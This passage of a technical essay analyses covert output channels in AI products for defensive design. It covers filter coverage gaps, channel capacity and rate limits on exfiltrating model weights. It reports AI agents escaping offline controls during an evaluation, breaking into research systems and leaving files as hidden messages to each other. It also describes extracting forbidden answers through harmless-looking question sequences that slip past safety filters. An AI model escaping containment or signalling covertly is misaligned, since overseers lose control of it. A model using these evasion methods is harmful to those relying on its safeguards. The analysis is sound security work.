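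That estimate is probably too optimistic for the route EchoLeak used. OpenAI trained the agent to ask the user before taking actions that change something in the world, and opening a web page doesn't look like one. If the agent asked before opening every page, it would be too annoying to use, and most people would soon stop reading the requests.

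## Finding every output channel

Developers can guard only the channels they have found, and indirect ones, like the route EchoLeak took through an approved service, are easy to overlook. Designers of secure operating systems faced the same problem with covert channels and developed systematic ways to search for them. One of these, Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, can be adapted to an AI product, though the results are less conclusive than in a conventional system.

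### Kemmerer's matrix step by step

Kemmerer wanted a method that would work on an English description of a system, a formal specification or the finished code. The method has five steps.

1. List every attribute of every resource that more than one program can read or change. A file has several attributes, because one program may be able to see only whether it is locked and another only its size. Each attribute gets a row.
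2. List the system's basic operations, such as opening, reading or locking a file. Each operation gets a column.
3. Go through the description of each operation, marking R where it refers to an attribute and M where it modifies one. In an English description, "if" and "checks" usually signal an R, and "set" and "change" an M.
4. Add indirect flows. Suppose that logging in reads the password file and updates a list of active users, and that a second operation reads the list. The second operation might reveal something about the passwords, so it gets an R in the password row too. The analyst repeats this until no new marks appear.
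5. Examine each attribute that a sender can modify and a receiver can detect, and look for a way to communicate through it.

A lecture in UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) gives a small example in which two programs, High and Low, share a file system. High handles secrets that Low must not learn. Creating a file succeeds only if the file does not already exist. The other operations need an existing file and the right security label. The table shows three of the attributes.

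| Attribute | Read | Write | Delete | Create |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | R | R | R, M | R, M |
| Security label | R | R | R | M |
| Size | R | M | M | M |

Every row contains both letters, so all three attributes are candidates. The security labels stop Low from reading a secret file's size, but they don't stop Low from trying to create a file with a name that High also knows. If the attempt fails, the file must already exist, so High can send a one by creating the file and a zero by not creating it. The programs also have to take turns, and in the lecture they use two more files to signal this.

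Kemmerer concedes that finding such an arrangement takes imagination and insight. The matrix shortens the search by ruling out attributes that could not work. Gligor's handbook, part of the *Rainbow Books* series, gives four labels for the result. Three cover cases where the two programs already have a legal channel, the receiver learns nothing useful, or the sender and receiver are the same program. The fourth, a potential covert channel, covers everything else.

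The matrix will miss any operation that is missing from the description used to build it. Gligor compares two analyses of three variables in Secure Xenix, a version of UNIX, one based on the reference manuals and the other an automated analysis of the source code. The analysis based on the manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. But analyzing source code by hand is slow, and took two programmer-years for Secure Xenix.

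Early automated tools also raised many false alarms. On SCOMP, a secure Honeywell system, one tool could not prove that 68 information flows were legal, but only 14 of them caused covert channels. The matrix avoids many such alarms because the analyst doesn't have to assign a security level to every internal variable.

### Covert flow trees

A matrix shows which attributes connect two programs, but not which operations the programs would have to perform or in what order. *Covert flow trees* (Kemmerer and Porras, 1991) introduced a method that finds these sequences by working backwards from a goal. The goal, at the top of the tree, is to send information through one attribute, such as whether a file is locked. Below it are two branches, one for changing the attribute and one for detecting the change, and both must succeed. Each branch then divides into alternative operations.

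In the UC Davis example, a sender can change the attribute by locking or unlocking the file. A receiver can detect the change in two ways. It can use an operation that reports whether the file is locked, or it can try to open the file, which works only if the file is unlocked, and then check whether it is open. Combined with the two ways to change the attribute, this makes four sequences. A designer who noticed only the reporting operation could remove it and still leave the receiver able to detect the change by trying to open the file.

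### Noninterference

Noninterference is a condition that a secure system should meet, and analysts find channels by looking for places where the system breaks it. According to Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. Call the groups G and H, and let w be any sequence of commands from any users. Let purge(w, G) be the same sequence with all of G's commands deleted, and let view(u, w) be what user u sees after the sequence w. Then, in slightly simplified notation, G does not interfere with H if

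view(u, w) = view(u, purge(w, G))

for every sequence w and every user u in H.

The file example fails this test. If High creates a file and Low then tries to create the same one, Low sees a failure. If the analyst deletes High's command and runs the sequence again, Low sees a success. Low sees a different result in each run, so High can send information to Low.

Nobody can run every possible sequence, so analysts check one command at a time. They treat two states as equivalent for Low if Low can't tell them apart, either immediately or after any further commands. If each of High's commands always leaves the system in a state equivalent for Low to the previous one, High does not interfere with Low. Goguen and Meseguer later proved that this check is sufficient.

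Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both noninterference and the matrix to the design of the Honeywell Secure Ada Target. According to a UC Davis lecture, the matrix revealed two covert channels, one using an object's security level and the other its type. The lecture also uses noninterference to find a channel in object creation. The system gave no error message when creation failed, but this did not close the channel, because Low could still detect the failure by writing to the object and trying to read the result.

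Noninterference gives a more definite answer than the matrix and avoids false alarms about illegal flows, but it needs a precise description of the system's states and commands. Timing is particularly hard to include because the analyst has to represent the order of events as part of the state.

For AI systems, the definition fits data theft better than misuse. If an agent reads private mail, the mail's contents should not affect what a stranger can see. In misuse, there is no command to delete from the sequence, because the model learned the restricted content in training. The user is also supposed to see the model's answers, except those the policy forbids.

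### A matrix for an AI product

An AI product therefore needs different columns. The rows now list attributes of the output, such as visible text, pixels, link addresses and timing. The columns record whether the model can set each attribute, who can read it and which filter inspects it.

Kemmerer's matrix had no column for filters. If two programs must not communicate, any path between them is a problem, whatever it carries. But a chatbot and its user are allowed to communicate, so almost every row would get Gligor's label for legal channels and be dismissed. The rows that matter for misuse are those where one party can write and another can read, but no filter checks what passes between them.

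A hypothetical chat product at first produces only text, and a text filter checks every answer. The developer then adds image generation and code execution, so the model can write and run programs and give the user the files they produce. The programs run on an isolated machine with no internet connection. The developer also adds an image filter trained to detect nudity and violence, but leaves the text filter connected only to the chat answers.

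| Output attribute | Model can set it before | Model can set it after | Who can read it | Which filter inspects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text | Yes | Yes | User | Text filter |
| Link addresses | Yes | Yes | User, owner of the linked server | Text filter |
| Timing of the answer | Roughly | Precisely | User, network observers | None |
| Scene in a picture | No | Yes | User | Picture filter |
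| Words in a picture | No | Yes | User | None |
| File contents | No | Yes | User, programs that open the file | None |
| Field names in a data file | No | Yes | User, programs that open the file | None |
| File metadata, such as the title | No | Yes | User, programs that open the file | None |
| Requests to outside servers | No | Only indirectly | Owners of the servers | None |

Before the upgrade, timing was the only unfiltered channel the model could control, and it is of little use to someone who wants instructions. The upgrade adds four more that the model can control directly: words in pictures, file contents, field names and metadata. Three of these come from code execution, although image generation might look like the riskier feature.

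The last row is the reason to keep Kemmerer's fourth step, because the row seems at first to have no writer. The model's programs run on an isolated machine and can't contact an outside server, but the model can write a web page that loads a picture from one. Opening that page would send data out, much as EchoLeak did.

New features can also change existing rows. A model that only writes text has little control over when its answer arrives, but a program can wait an exact number of seconds before finishing. A developer who listed only the attributes of the new features would miss this change.

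An attribute needs its own row whenever a filter could miss it while covering the rest of the output. With a single row for pictures, for example, the entry "picture filter" would hide that no filter checks the words in the pictures.

#### Recording what a filter covers

Someone relying on product documentation could easily fill in the last column wrongly. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, offers content filters that detect harmful text and images in prompts and responses. The filters are part of a product called Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. But AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* lists image generation models among those that do not support guardrails. A customer who read only the general description might enter these filters as covering generated images, which they don't.

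The gaps differ between services. AWS's *Concepts* describes an interface for running safety checks that accepts only text, though its format allows pictures and documents to be added later. In 2025, Microsoft did not apply its content filtering system to prompts and outputs processed by audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. When AWS introduced image filtering, it acknowledged that a system might block a harmful description but let through a picture of similar content.

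Coverage can also depend on a setting. agentgateway is software that passes requests between applications and models. When it checks a request with guardrails, it includes ordinary messages and tool results by default, but not tool arguments, which are the values the model gave the tool. An operator can include the arguments too. Messages, tool results and tool arguments therefore need separate rows, and the developer should record the setting in use rather than what the product could check.

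### Where the matrix falls short

#### No specification for the model

Kemmerer's third step requires a description of what each operation reads and changes. A developer has the source code for the software around a model, but nothing comparable for the model itself. Nobody can read its weights and mark which parts of the input will affect which parts of the output. An analyst of an AI model is therefore in much the same position as the analysts Gligor warned about, who had only a system's manuals and so had to treat it as a black box and rely on guesses or on analogies with systems known to contain channels.

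A cautious analyst can assume that the model may set every part of its output, and that each part may depend on everything the model has read. This assumption is safe but not very informative, because it connects every input to every output. The same difficulty affects information-flow control, in which software labels data and checks the labels before the data leaves. *Flowsh* (2026) gives the usual rule for combining labels that list who may read a document. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read anything derived from both. An agent that reads many private documents could soon have no one it may send an answer to, even if the answer used only one of them.

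More precise tracking would require knowing which inputs the answer used. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this an open challenge for language models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information each output carries about each input. It also suggests using the model's internals to extract an algorithm that behaves like the model and that software could analyse. If researchers could do this reliably, they would have something close to the missing specification.

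Until then, analysts can prove more about the software around the model. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) present a programming language for agents in which every value and conversation carries a label. They treat the model as a black box that returns random answers and prove a form of noninterference for every program in the language. Because the answers are random, the condition compares the probabilities of what an observer might see. The guarantee does not cover information that leaks through whether a program finishes. On simulated banking tasks, an agent written in the language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

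Garby and colleagues also found two channels in CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks labels through an agent's code. CaMeL marks a variable as secret if the program changes it because of a secret. If the program skips the change, CaMeL leaves the variable marked as public, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the secret.

The second channel was in an ordinary retry loop, outside the part that CaMeL tracked. Whether the security policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. Even with the source code, CaMeL's designers missed some leaks of exactly the kind they were looking for, so a developer filling in a matrix by hand will probably miss some too.

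#### Open-ended encodings

The row for visible text covers English, Tajik and every code that both the model and the reader understand. An ordinary message can also carry hidden data in its details. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) lists hidden routes through text, structured fields, pictures, sound, and the size and timing of messages. No list of encodings can be complete, because a sender and receiver can always agree on another.

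Developers have a better chance of finding every output channel if they list the exits from the system. They can log everything that leaves the product, including files, requests and error messages, and check that every byte belongs to a channel on the list. They need to check timing separately because it isn't part of the bytes. This process could reveal a debugging feature that sends prompts to an outside server, but it won't reveal a new code hidden in the visible text.

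Even a full list of output channels doesn't show what they can carry together. In *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis*, Browne observes that analysts usually study covert channels one at a time, which makes it difficult to judge how thorough they have been. Browne calls a set of channels complete if, working together, they can carry the largest possible covert flow out of the system. An analyst can't meet this standard just by checking each channel separately.

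Meaning can also depend on a combination of media, as in video with sound. The matrix can help if the developer marks rows whose outputs reach the same person in one response and tests them together.

### Testing the model's skill in each medium

A row with a writer, a reader and no inspector shows that a path exists, but not that the model can use it to deliver anything. Operating-system analysts also had to separate potential channels from real ones. In Secure Xenix, for example, starting a new process changed the table of open files, but only by raising a counter, which a sender could not use as a signal. Gligor's tables mark such a change with a lowercase "a" and a usable one with a capital "A".

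Analysts could work out the difference from how the system behaved. For an AI model, the difference depends on the model's skill, which can change with retraining even if every cell in the matrix stays the same. An early image generator and a recent one would have the same entries for words in a picture, although only the recent one can write a page of instructions. In the earlier product, w × r × (1 − f), the matrix identifies rows where somebody can read the output and f is zero or unknown, but it doesn't estimate w.

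A developer can estimate the skill part of w by testing the model through each medium. The model must answer questions with known answers in the form that the row describes, and graders see only what a recipient would see. OpenAI's tests with drawn answers did this for pictures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in chat, 74 in pictures, 79 in files and 6 when it can use only field names. Pictures and files then need filters nearly as good as the one for chat. A filter for field names is less urgent until a later version of the model scores higher with them.

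The questions should be harmless but require similar knowledge and precision to restricted content. Otherwise the developer could mistake a refusal for a lack of skill and leave a channel open that the model is able to use. Testing a version without refusal training is another way to tell refusal from inability. *Modal Aphasia* also suggests that a model may perform better in other media than in chat, so its chat score isn't a reliable upper limit.

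Testing only short answers can also give false reassurance. A model that fails to convey content through field names in a short reply may succeed when it can spread the content over a large file. Short tests can also overstate a model's ability, since a model that can draw a one-word answer may not be able to draw a legible page. The test should therefore include outputs as long as the product allows.

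Testing should also use the complete product rather than the model alone. A model that can't draw legible letters directly may be able to write a program that prints them in a picture, so code execution can improve its output in a medium it already had. Testing the hypothetical chat product's image generation and code execution separately would miss this.

Finally, some testers should work without the matrix. The developer can set the filters to block a harmless marker phrase, then ask these testers to get the model to deliver it by any route they can find. If a successful route is already in the matrix, a filter is missing or weak. If it isn't, the developer adds a row for it and checks which other features use the same exit.

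## Measuring how much a channel can carry

A channel that leaks one word a day is usually less urgent than one that leaks a page a second. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, gives an exact way to measure these rates. The measure works well for passwords and files, where a thief needs particular bits, but much less well for dangerous knowledge, because the harm depends on what the bits mean and on what the recipient already knows.

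### Mutual information and capacity

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, explain the theory for people who analyse secure systems. It starts with surprise. A symbol with probability P(x) carries −log₂ P(x) bits of surprise, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit and a certain event carries none. Entropy is the average surprise:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

Let X be the symbol that the sender puts into a channel and Y the symbol that the receiver gets out. If the channel is noisy, the receiver may still be unsure about X after seeing Y. H(X | Y) stands for the average uncertainty that remains. Mutual information is the uncertainty that the channel has removed:

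I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

In a channel without noise, the receiver can determine X exactly from Y, so the mutual information equals H(X). If Y is independent of X, the receiver learns nothing about X and the mutual information is zero.

The sender can't change the noise but can choose how often to use each symbol. Capacity is the most mutual information that any such choice achieves:

C = max I(X; Y)

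This gives the capacity in bits per use. To get bits per second, the analyst divides the mutual information by the average time a symbol takes and maximizes the result. A defender can therefore reduce the capacity by adding noise or slowing the symbols.

When symbols take different times to send, a sender may need to use some more often than others to reach the channel's capacity. Suppose that sending a 0 takes one second and sending a 1 takes two. Every message that lasts t seconds begins with one or the other, so the number of possible messages is N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2). This number grows by a factor of about 1.618 each second, which gives a capacity of log₂ 1.618, or 0.694 bits per second. A sender who used 0 and 1 equally often would send only 0.667 bits per second.

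Gligor's handbook in *The Rainbow Books* applies a method of this kind, which Millen developed, to two channels in Secure Xenix. The directory channel, in which the receiver tries to delete a directory and checks for an error, had a capacity of about half a bit per second. The other channel, in which the sender fills a system table, could carry almost 48 bits per second. Both figures are for the case where no other program is running and the two sides lose no time synchronizing. Other programs can reduce the rate by up to about 75 percent, but a defender can't count on them running.

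### A worked example with text in a picture

The same formulas apply to an image generator that draws text. Assume an alphabet of 27 symbols, the 26 letters and a space. The generator draws each character wrongly with probability e, and when it does, any of the other 26 is equally likely to appear. Engineers call this a q-ary symmetric channel. *A Fresh Look at Coding for q-ary Symmetric Channels* (2009) describes its use as a model of errors in packets of data. Its capacity in bits per character is

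C = log₂ 27 − H(e) − e log₂ 26

where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e).

The first term, about 4.75 bits, is the entropy of a character when the sender uses all 27 equally often. The other two terms measure the reader's remaining uncertainty. H(e) is the uncertainty about whether a given character is right. A character is wrong with probability e, and any of the 26 others could then be the correct one, which adds e log₂ 26.

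At an error rate of 50 percent, the sum is 4.75 − 1 − 2.35, or about 1.4 bits per character.

| Error rate | Bits per character | 20 characters | 1,500 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.40 | 28 | 2,107 |
| 10% | 3.82 | 76 | 5,724 |
| 1% | 4.63 | 93 | 6,941 |
| 0% | 4.75 | 95 | 7,132 |

An early image generator that draws 20 characters and gets half of them wrong can carry about 28 bits per picture. A later one that draws 1,500 characters, roughly a page, and gets 1 percent wrong can carry about 6,900 bits. The extra length accounts for a factor of 75 in this 250-fold increase, and the better spelling for only 3.3.

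That comparison undervalues spelling. Capacity is the most information a sender could convey with an ideal code, which adds enough redundancy for the receiver to correct the errors. Ideal codes need long messages, and people don't write ordinary sentences in them. A person looking at 20 characters with half of them wrong would probably get nothing at all, so 28 bits is an upper limit that real use won't approach.

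The ceiling is also far too high for English text. Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) defines the entropy of a language as the average number of binary digits needed per letter when text is encoded as efficiently as possible. English needs few because much of it is predictable, such as the U after a Q. Shannon put the figure between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, and *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists later estimates of up to 1.77. A page of 1,500 characters therefore holds about 900 to 2,700 bits of English. The rest of the capacity isn't entirely wasted, since predictability lets readers correct occasional misspellings.

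A picture can carry more than the formula gives, though, for two reasons. First, if the generator's errors follow a pattern, such as drawing a Q for an O, the reader can allow for it and lose less. Second, the pixels can hold data as well as the letters. A picture with 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has more than three million colour values, and a program that set the lowest-order bit of each could hide about 450 times as much data as a page of text at 1 percent error, without a person seeing any of it. Capacity therefore depends on the receiver, and a developer has to work it out for a particular one. For misuse, the receiver is normally someone reading the words.

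### The thresholds of 1985

Once analysts could measure a covert channel, they needed to know how fast was too fast. In the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, the US Department of Defense (1985) gave three figures:

- Above 100 bits per second, a channel is high-capacity. Many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak as fast as it normally printed.
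- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings. Every system that handles several levels of secrecy has some slow channels built deep into its design, and removing them can cost a lot of performance.
- Above 0.1 bits per second, administrators should be able to audit the channel's use wherever possible.

Gligor's handbook concedes that no specific policy justified the two lower figures. It argues that the right limit depends on what the system protects. In one example, a system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images and has a channel that carries 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" threshold. Leaking each image would take about 200 seconds, so an hour of continuous use would release less than 0.2 percent of the collection, and an audit would very probably detect the leak. The handbook considers this threat negligible. In the other example, a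 system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel at 0.1 bits per second, slow enough to escape even the audit rule, would leak a key in under 11 minutes. The handbook suggests a limit of about 0.002 bits per second for this system.

Modern keys are longer, but a 256-bit key still passes through a channel of 0.1 bits per second in about 43 minutes.

Programs can also use several slow channels at once. The handbook notes this, and says that the criteria neither require nor recommend taking it into account. Ten channels at 0.09 bits per second would each fall below the audit threshold, but together they could leak the same key in under five minutes. This is a bigger problem for AI agents than it was for the programs of 1985, because a company can run thousands of copies of one agent, all with access to the same secret.

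The thresholds are of no use for the ordinary output of an AI product. If the generator in the example takes 30 seconds to draw its page, the text alone comes to about 230 bits per second, which counts as "high". Any chatbot that writes faster than a person can type would also count as "high". The Department of Defense was setting limits for channels that nobody needed, whereas users pay for the output channels of an AI product. The developer can't respond to a high figure by shutting a channel it offers as a feature, and bits per output is a more sensible unit for such a channel than bits per second.

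### The small message criterion

Moskowitz and Kang had a deeper objection to the thresholds. Capacity measures a channel's long-run rate, so a channel can have zero capacity and still leak a short secret perfectly.

Their example is a channel without noise that keeps getting slower. The first bit takes one clock tick, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is n / (2ⁿ − 1), which falls towards zero as n grows. The capacity is therefore zero, even though the channel delivers four bits in 15 ticks without error. They also mention a channel that carries 100 bits in its first tick and only noise after that, and its capacity is also zero.

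A more realistic channel behaves much like these artificial-looking examples. A hidden sender often has to change the normal traffic so little that an observer can't tell the difference. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015) showed that, for a certain class of noisy channels, the number of bits such a sender can transmit grows only as the square root of the number of uses, so four times as much traffic hides only twice as much data. The rate per use shrinks towards zero, but the total has no limit. If the hidden message could contain exactly √n bits after n uses, a 256-bit key would need 65,536 uses, which a busy system might get through in a day.

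To address this weakness, Moskowitz and Kang proposed the "small message criterion", under which a security policy should specify the length of a short message, the period during which it must not leak, and the fidelity below which a damaged copy is no longer a threat. Analysts would use the criterion alongside capacity.

To keep a 256-bit key safe for a year, a company must ensure that the channel carries fewer than 256 bits in that time, or about 0.7 bits a day. This limit is some 12,000 times stricter than the audit threshold. The accuracy of the copy also matters, though how much depends on the data. A thief who gets the key with one wrong bit has to try at most 256 corrections, so the company should treat that copy as a complete leak. A photograph can lose far more than one bit in 256 and still show everything, but a compressed file with a few errors may be impossible to open.

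Moskowitz and Kang did not propose values for the three quantities and left the trade-offs with performance to later work. The criterion is useful mainly because designers must name the secret to apply it. Whether "less than one bit per second" is an acceptable limit depends on which message would be too much to leak.

### Limits that work because the secret is large

Limiting how fast data can leave can be a strong defence for a large enough secret, such as the weights of a large AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

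In May 2025, Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, these included limits on how fast data can flow out of the computing environments where the weights are kept. If someone tries to copy the weights, security systems should detect the unusual traffic and can then block it. In its full report, Anthropic called the limits preliminary and more experimental than its other new controls. It expected to lower them over time until even a thief who had broken into much of the company's system would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. It also said it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

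The defence works if the permitted rate, multiplied by the time it takes to notice the theft, is much less than the size of the weights. If a model's weights filled one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, a thief could copy them in a little over two hours at a billion bits per second, but would need about three months at a million. Even at the slower rate, a 256-bit key would get out in a quarter of a millisecond, so a limit that protects the weights for months does not protect passwords stored beside them.

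New output media make such limits harder to set, because a limit can't be lower than the traffic the business needs. A text answer takes up a few thousand bytes, while a picture might take up a million. At that size, the 4 billion pictures that people create each week with OpenAI's tools would come to 4,000 terabytes. A limit on the total would barely slow a thief who could hide data in that stream. The developer would have to cap each path separately and keep the machines that hold the weights off those with high capacity. Anthropic also put nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders outside the scope of these measures.

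### Why bits are a poor measure of harmful knowledge

Keys and weights are unusual secrets because a thief needs specific bits and has no use for others. With instructions, the same number of bits can be harmless or dangerous, depending on the content and the reader. A page on baking bread and a page on making a poison may both contain 2,000 bits. One correct temperature is useless to a novice without the rest of the procedure, but it may be all that an expert is missing.

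Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, tried to measure what actually matters, which is how much closer the recipient gets to a forbidden answer. Their work follows from the earlier argument in *LLM Censorship* that users can assemble something harmful from harmless pieces. They let p₁ be the recipient's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before talking to the model, and p₂ the confidence afterwards. The leakage is then

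p₂ log (p₂ / p₁)

Multiplying the logarithm by p₂ makes a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 count as a leak 100 times as large as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009. The logarithm alone would give both the same value because both are ninefold, even though the recipient still has almost no idea after the second.

Their leakage measure also differs from mutual information because it sums only over the forbidden answers. Mutual information rises whenever the recipient becomes more certain about anything. If the model convinces someone of a harmless wrong answer, mutual information is large but the leakage measure is zero.

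In the experiment, a small model acted as a malicious user questioning a larger one. The forbidden questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. Glukhov and colleagues kept only questions that Llama Guard 3, an open safety filter, flagged as unsafe, and used the same filter to check everything that passed between the two models. They compared having the small model ask several ordinary-looking questions and work out the answer itself with having it use an existing jailbreak, a technique for making a model give the forbidden answer outright. Each attempt typically took six exchanges.

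| Questioner and strategy | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Filter alarms per attempt (biology, chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary-looking questions | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34, 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary-looking questions | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03, 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B, jailbreak | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15, 2.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreak | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13, 0.58 |

The ordinary-looking questions leaked more information in every comparison and were flagged less often. The difference was statistically significant in every case except Mistral-7B on chemistry. The filter's recall, f in the earlier product, is a poor measure of this leakage because it counts only violating outputs, and most of these outputs violated nothing. A filter could therefore have perfect recall and still let the answer through in pieces.

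The results do not show that anyone could build a weapon this way. Choosing the right option on a test is much easier than carrying out a procedure, and the questioners were small models with limited knowledge. An expert might have gained less, because p₁ would have been higher.

#### The price of a guaranteed limit

Glukhov and colleagues also worked out when a limit on leakage can be guaranteed. Suppose each answer leaks at most ε on average. If the answers are independent given what the user already believes, k answers leak at most kε. Otherwise, the bound needs an extra term.

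A service could enforce the limit by replacing answers with blanks at random, giving the real answer with probability ε divided by the leakage of the worst possible answer. Suppose the worst answer leaks 1 unit and the developer accepts a total leakage of 0.1 over 100 questions, so ε is 0.001 per question. The service could then answer only one question in a thousand. Honest users who ask about the same subjects would also lose 99.9 percent of the value, so the service would not be commercially viable.

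Glukhov and colleagues show that a trade-off of this kind is unavoidable for any method that guarantees the limit. An answer can be very useful only if the honest user's question is far enough from every forbidden one, or if the answer makes a malicious user more confident of something harmless. The calculation is also difficult in practice because it requires a list of forbidden questions and some account of what malicious users already believe. A test like WMDP provides rough substitutes for both, but no developer has the real ones, so the measure is better for comparing two models or two filters than for certifying that either is safe. The limit also covers a fixed number of questions, which a user can exceed by opening a second account.

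### When one bit is enough

Glukhov and colleagues assume in their measure that somebody else has decided which answers are forbidden. In June 2026, Schroeder de Witt considered what happens when the sender can choose the most damaging thing to reveal, and called this the strategic confinement problem.

In Lampson's original problem, a service can hide about ten bits of a customer's data in the amount of a bill. If the service is an ordinary program, the customer might reasonably accept this, because ten bits are a tiny fraction of the file and nothing makes the program leak one fragment rather than another. But if the service and its owner are both capable agents who know a lot about the world, each can work out, without any discussion, that the fact worth knowing is whether the customer is about to default on a loan. The channel then only has to carry a yes or no, which is one bit, so cutting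 the leak from ten bits to one would hardly reduce the harm.

Schroeder de Witt concludes that a limit on leakage also limits harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic, meaning it doesn't pick what to leak for its effect.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available.

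The capacity condition can be very strict. If one patient in a hundred has a certain diagnosis, the entropy of whether a particular patient has it is H(0.01), or about 0.08 bits. To meet the condition, the channel would have to carry less than that in total about the patient. When the harm requires leaking many bits, as with model weights, ordinary capacity limits are still enough.

This could be described as data compression, which information theory has always allowed for. Schroeder de Witt accepts that the mathematics is not new, and that an existing field, quantitative information flow, already weighs leaks by their value to an adversary. But in those models the analyst decides in advance what is valuable. The new claim is that the agents can decide this for themselves, using knowledge the analyst may not share.

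Another objection is that better AI should help the defender just as much. Schroeder de Witt replies that a better monitor mostly helps detect and narrow channels, and narrowing them fails to limit the harm. This seems too pessimistic. A monitor capable of analyzing the situation could also identify the most damaging facts, which a company could then withhold from the agent entirely.

The paper is a theoretical note and relies on other people's experiments to support its assumptions. Several of those experiments found that language models are good at settling on the same obvious choice without communicating. Preliminary work suggests that how reliably they do so depends on shared materials, repeated contact and common knowledge. None of this shows how often deployed agents would use the ability to leak information. A leaked bit is harmful only if the receiver can act on it, so a company can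 sometimes limit the damage by restricting what the receiver can do.

### When a limit on bits also limits harm

Schroeder de Witt's argument can apply to misuse even though the model normally isn't strategic, because the user is strategic and chooses the question. Someone who lacks a single fact can ask for it, and shared knowledge is no obstacle because the user and the model are talking openly in English. The remaining condition, capacity, depends on the user. A novice needs a long procedure with many correct steps, so the harm is spread over thousands of bits, and a filter that stops most of them helps a great deal. The filter helps less against an expert who needs only a yes or a no.

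Developers have largely assumed that the main threat is a novice who needs a lot of help. Anthropic's 2025 protections aimed to stop people from extracting long chains of information for making weapons, but explicitly not from getting single, commonly available facts. OpenAI similarly hypothesized that an attacker would need repeated troubleshooting. If they are right, the 250-fold growth in how much information a picture can carry matters much more than the few bits that leak through an odd field name.

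In theft through planted instructions, the agent may have no intention of leaking anything either. The attacker handles the strategy by specifying what to look for, and the instructions also supply whatever the two sides need to agree on. Again only the capacity condition can protect the victim, and whether it does depends on the size of the secret. A limit of a million bits a day would protect a large customer database for years, but not a six-digit login code, which has about 20 bits of entropy, or the fact that a company is about to be sold.

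Schroeder de Witt had in mind signalling between models, the case where a limit on bits is least reassuring. Two copies of one model share everything they learned in training, so they are about as able as any two agents could be to settle on the same fact to signal, which might be as small as whether anyone is watching. Subliminal learning is an exception because neither model chooses what to send.

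Even so, it is possible to calculate how much such a signal could carry if the agents have to use standard messages. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) considers an agent that picks from K of them. The task determines which message the agent ought to send, and e is now the probability that it sends a different one. Whatever private information the agent has, each message can reveal at most

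H(e) + e log₂ (K − 1)

bits of it. With K = 27, this is exactly the amount that noise destroyed in the example of the picture. There, unpredictable characters were a loss to the reader. Here, an unpredictable choice of message is the only room a hidden signal has.

If the agent departs from the expected message 1 percent of the time (e = 0.01), the limit is about 0.13 bits per message, so a 256-bit key would need at least 2,000 messages. A tighter limit of 2e, or 0.02 bits per message, applies to the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The agent would need about 50 messages to reveal that answer. Both limits cover the whole message, so they hold however it is decoded, but they depend on knowing e. A rate measured in testing applies to the test messages, and an agent that had nothing to hide during testing may depart from the expected message more often when it does.

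## Closing or narrowing a channel

After finding an unfiltered channel and estimating what it can carry, a developer can deal with it in six ways. The table lists them in rough order of strength.

| Remedy | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature | Anything that finds a path nobody knew about | Users lose the feature |
| Block outputs the filter cannot read | Content that looks readable and harmless | Rare languages, encrypted and compressed files |
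| Convert outputs to a standard form | The plain meaning | Exact wording and layout |
| Limit rate or size | Anything smaller than the limit | Delays, and no long outputs |
| Inspect the output in its own medium | Whatever the monitor misjudges | Computing, and harmless outputs blocked by mistake |
| Log outputs for later review | Everything, the first time | Privacy and staff time |

A developer can also train the model to refuse harmful requests in every medium, which leaves the channel open but makes the model less likely to produce harmful output through it.

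### Removing the feature

In 2026, OpenAI cut off its most advanced models from the live internet during training. In July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models had got past the controls that kept them offline and broken into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the models reached the internet through an internal service that supplies software packages. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart also left files on that service as messages to each other. This is a storage channel in Kemmerer's sense. Researchers had previously seen such signalling between models mostly in experiments designed to produce it.

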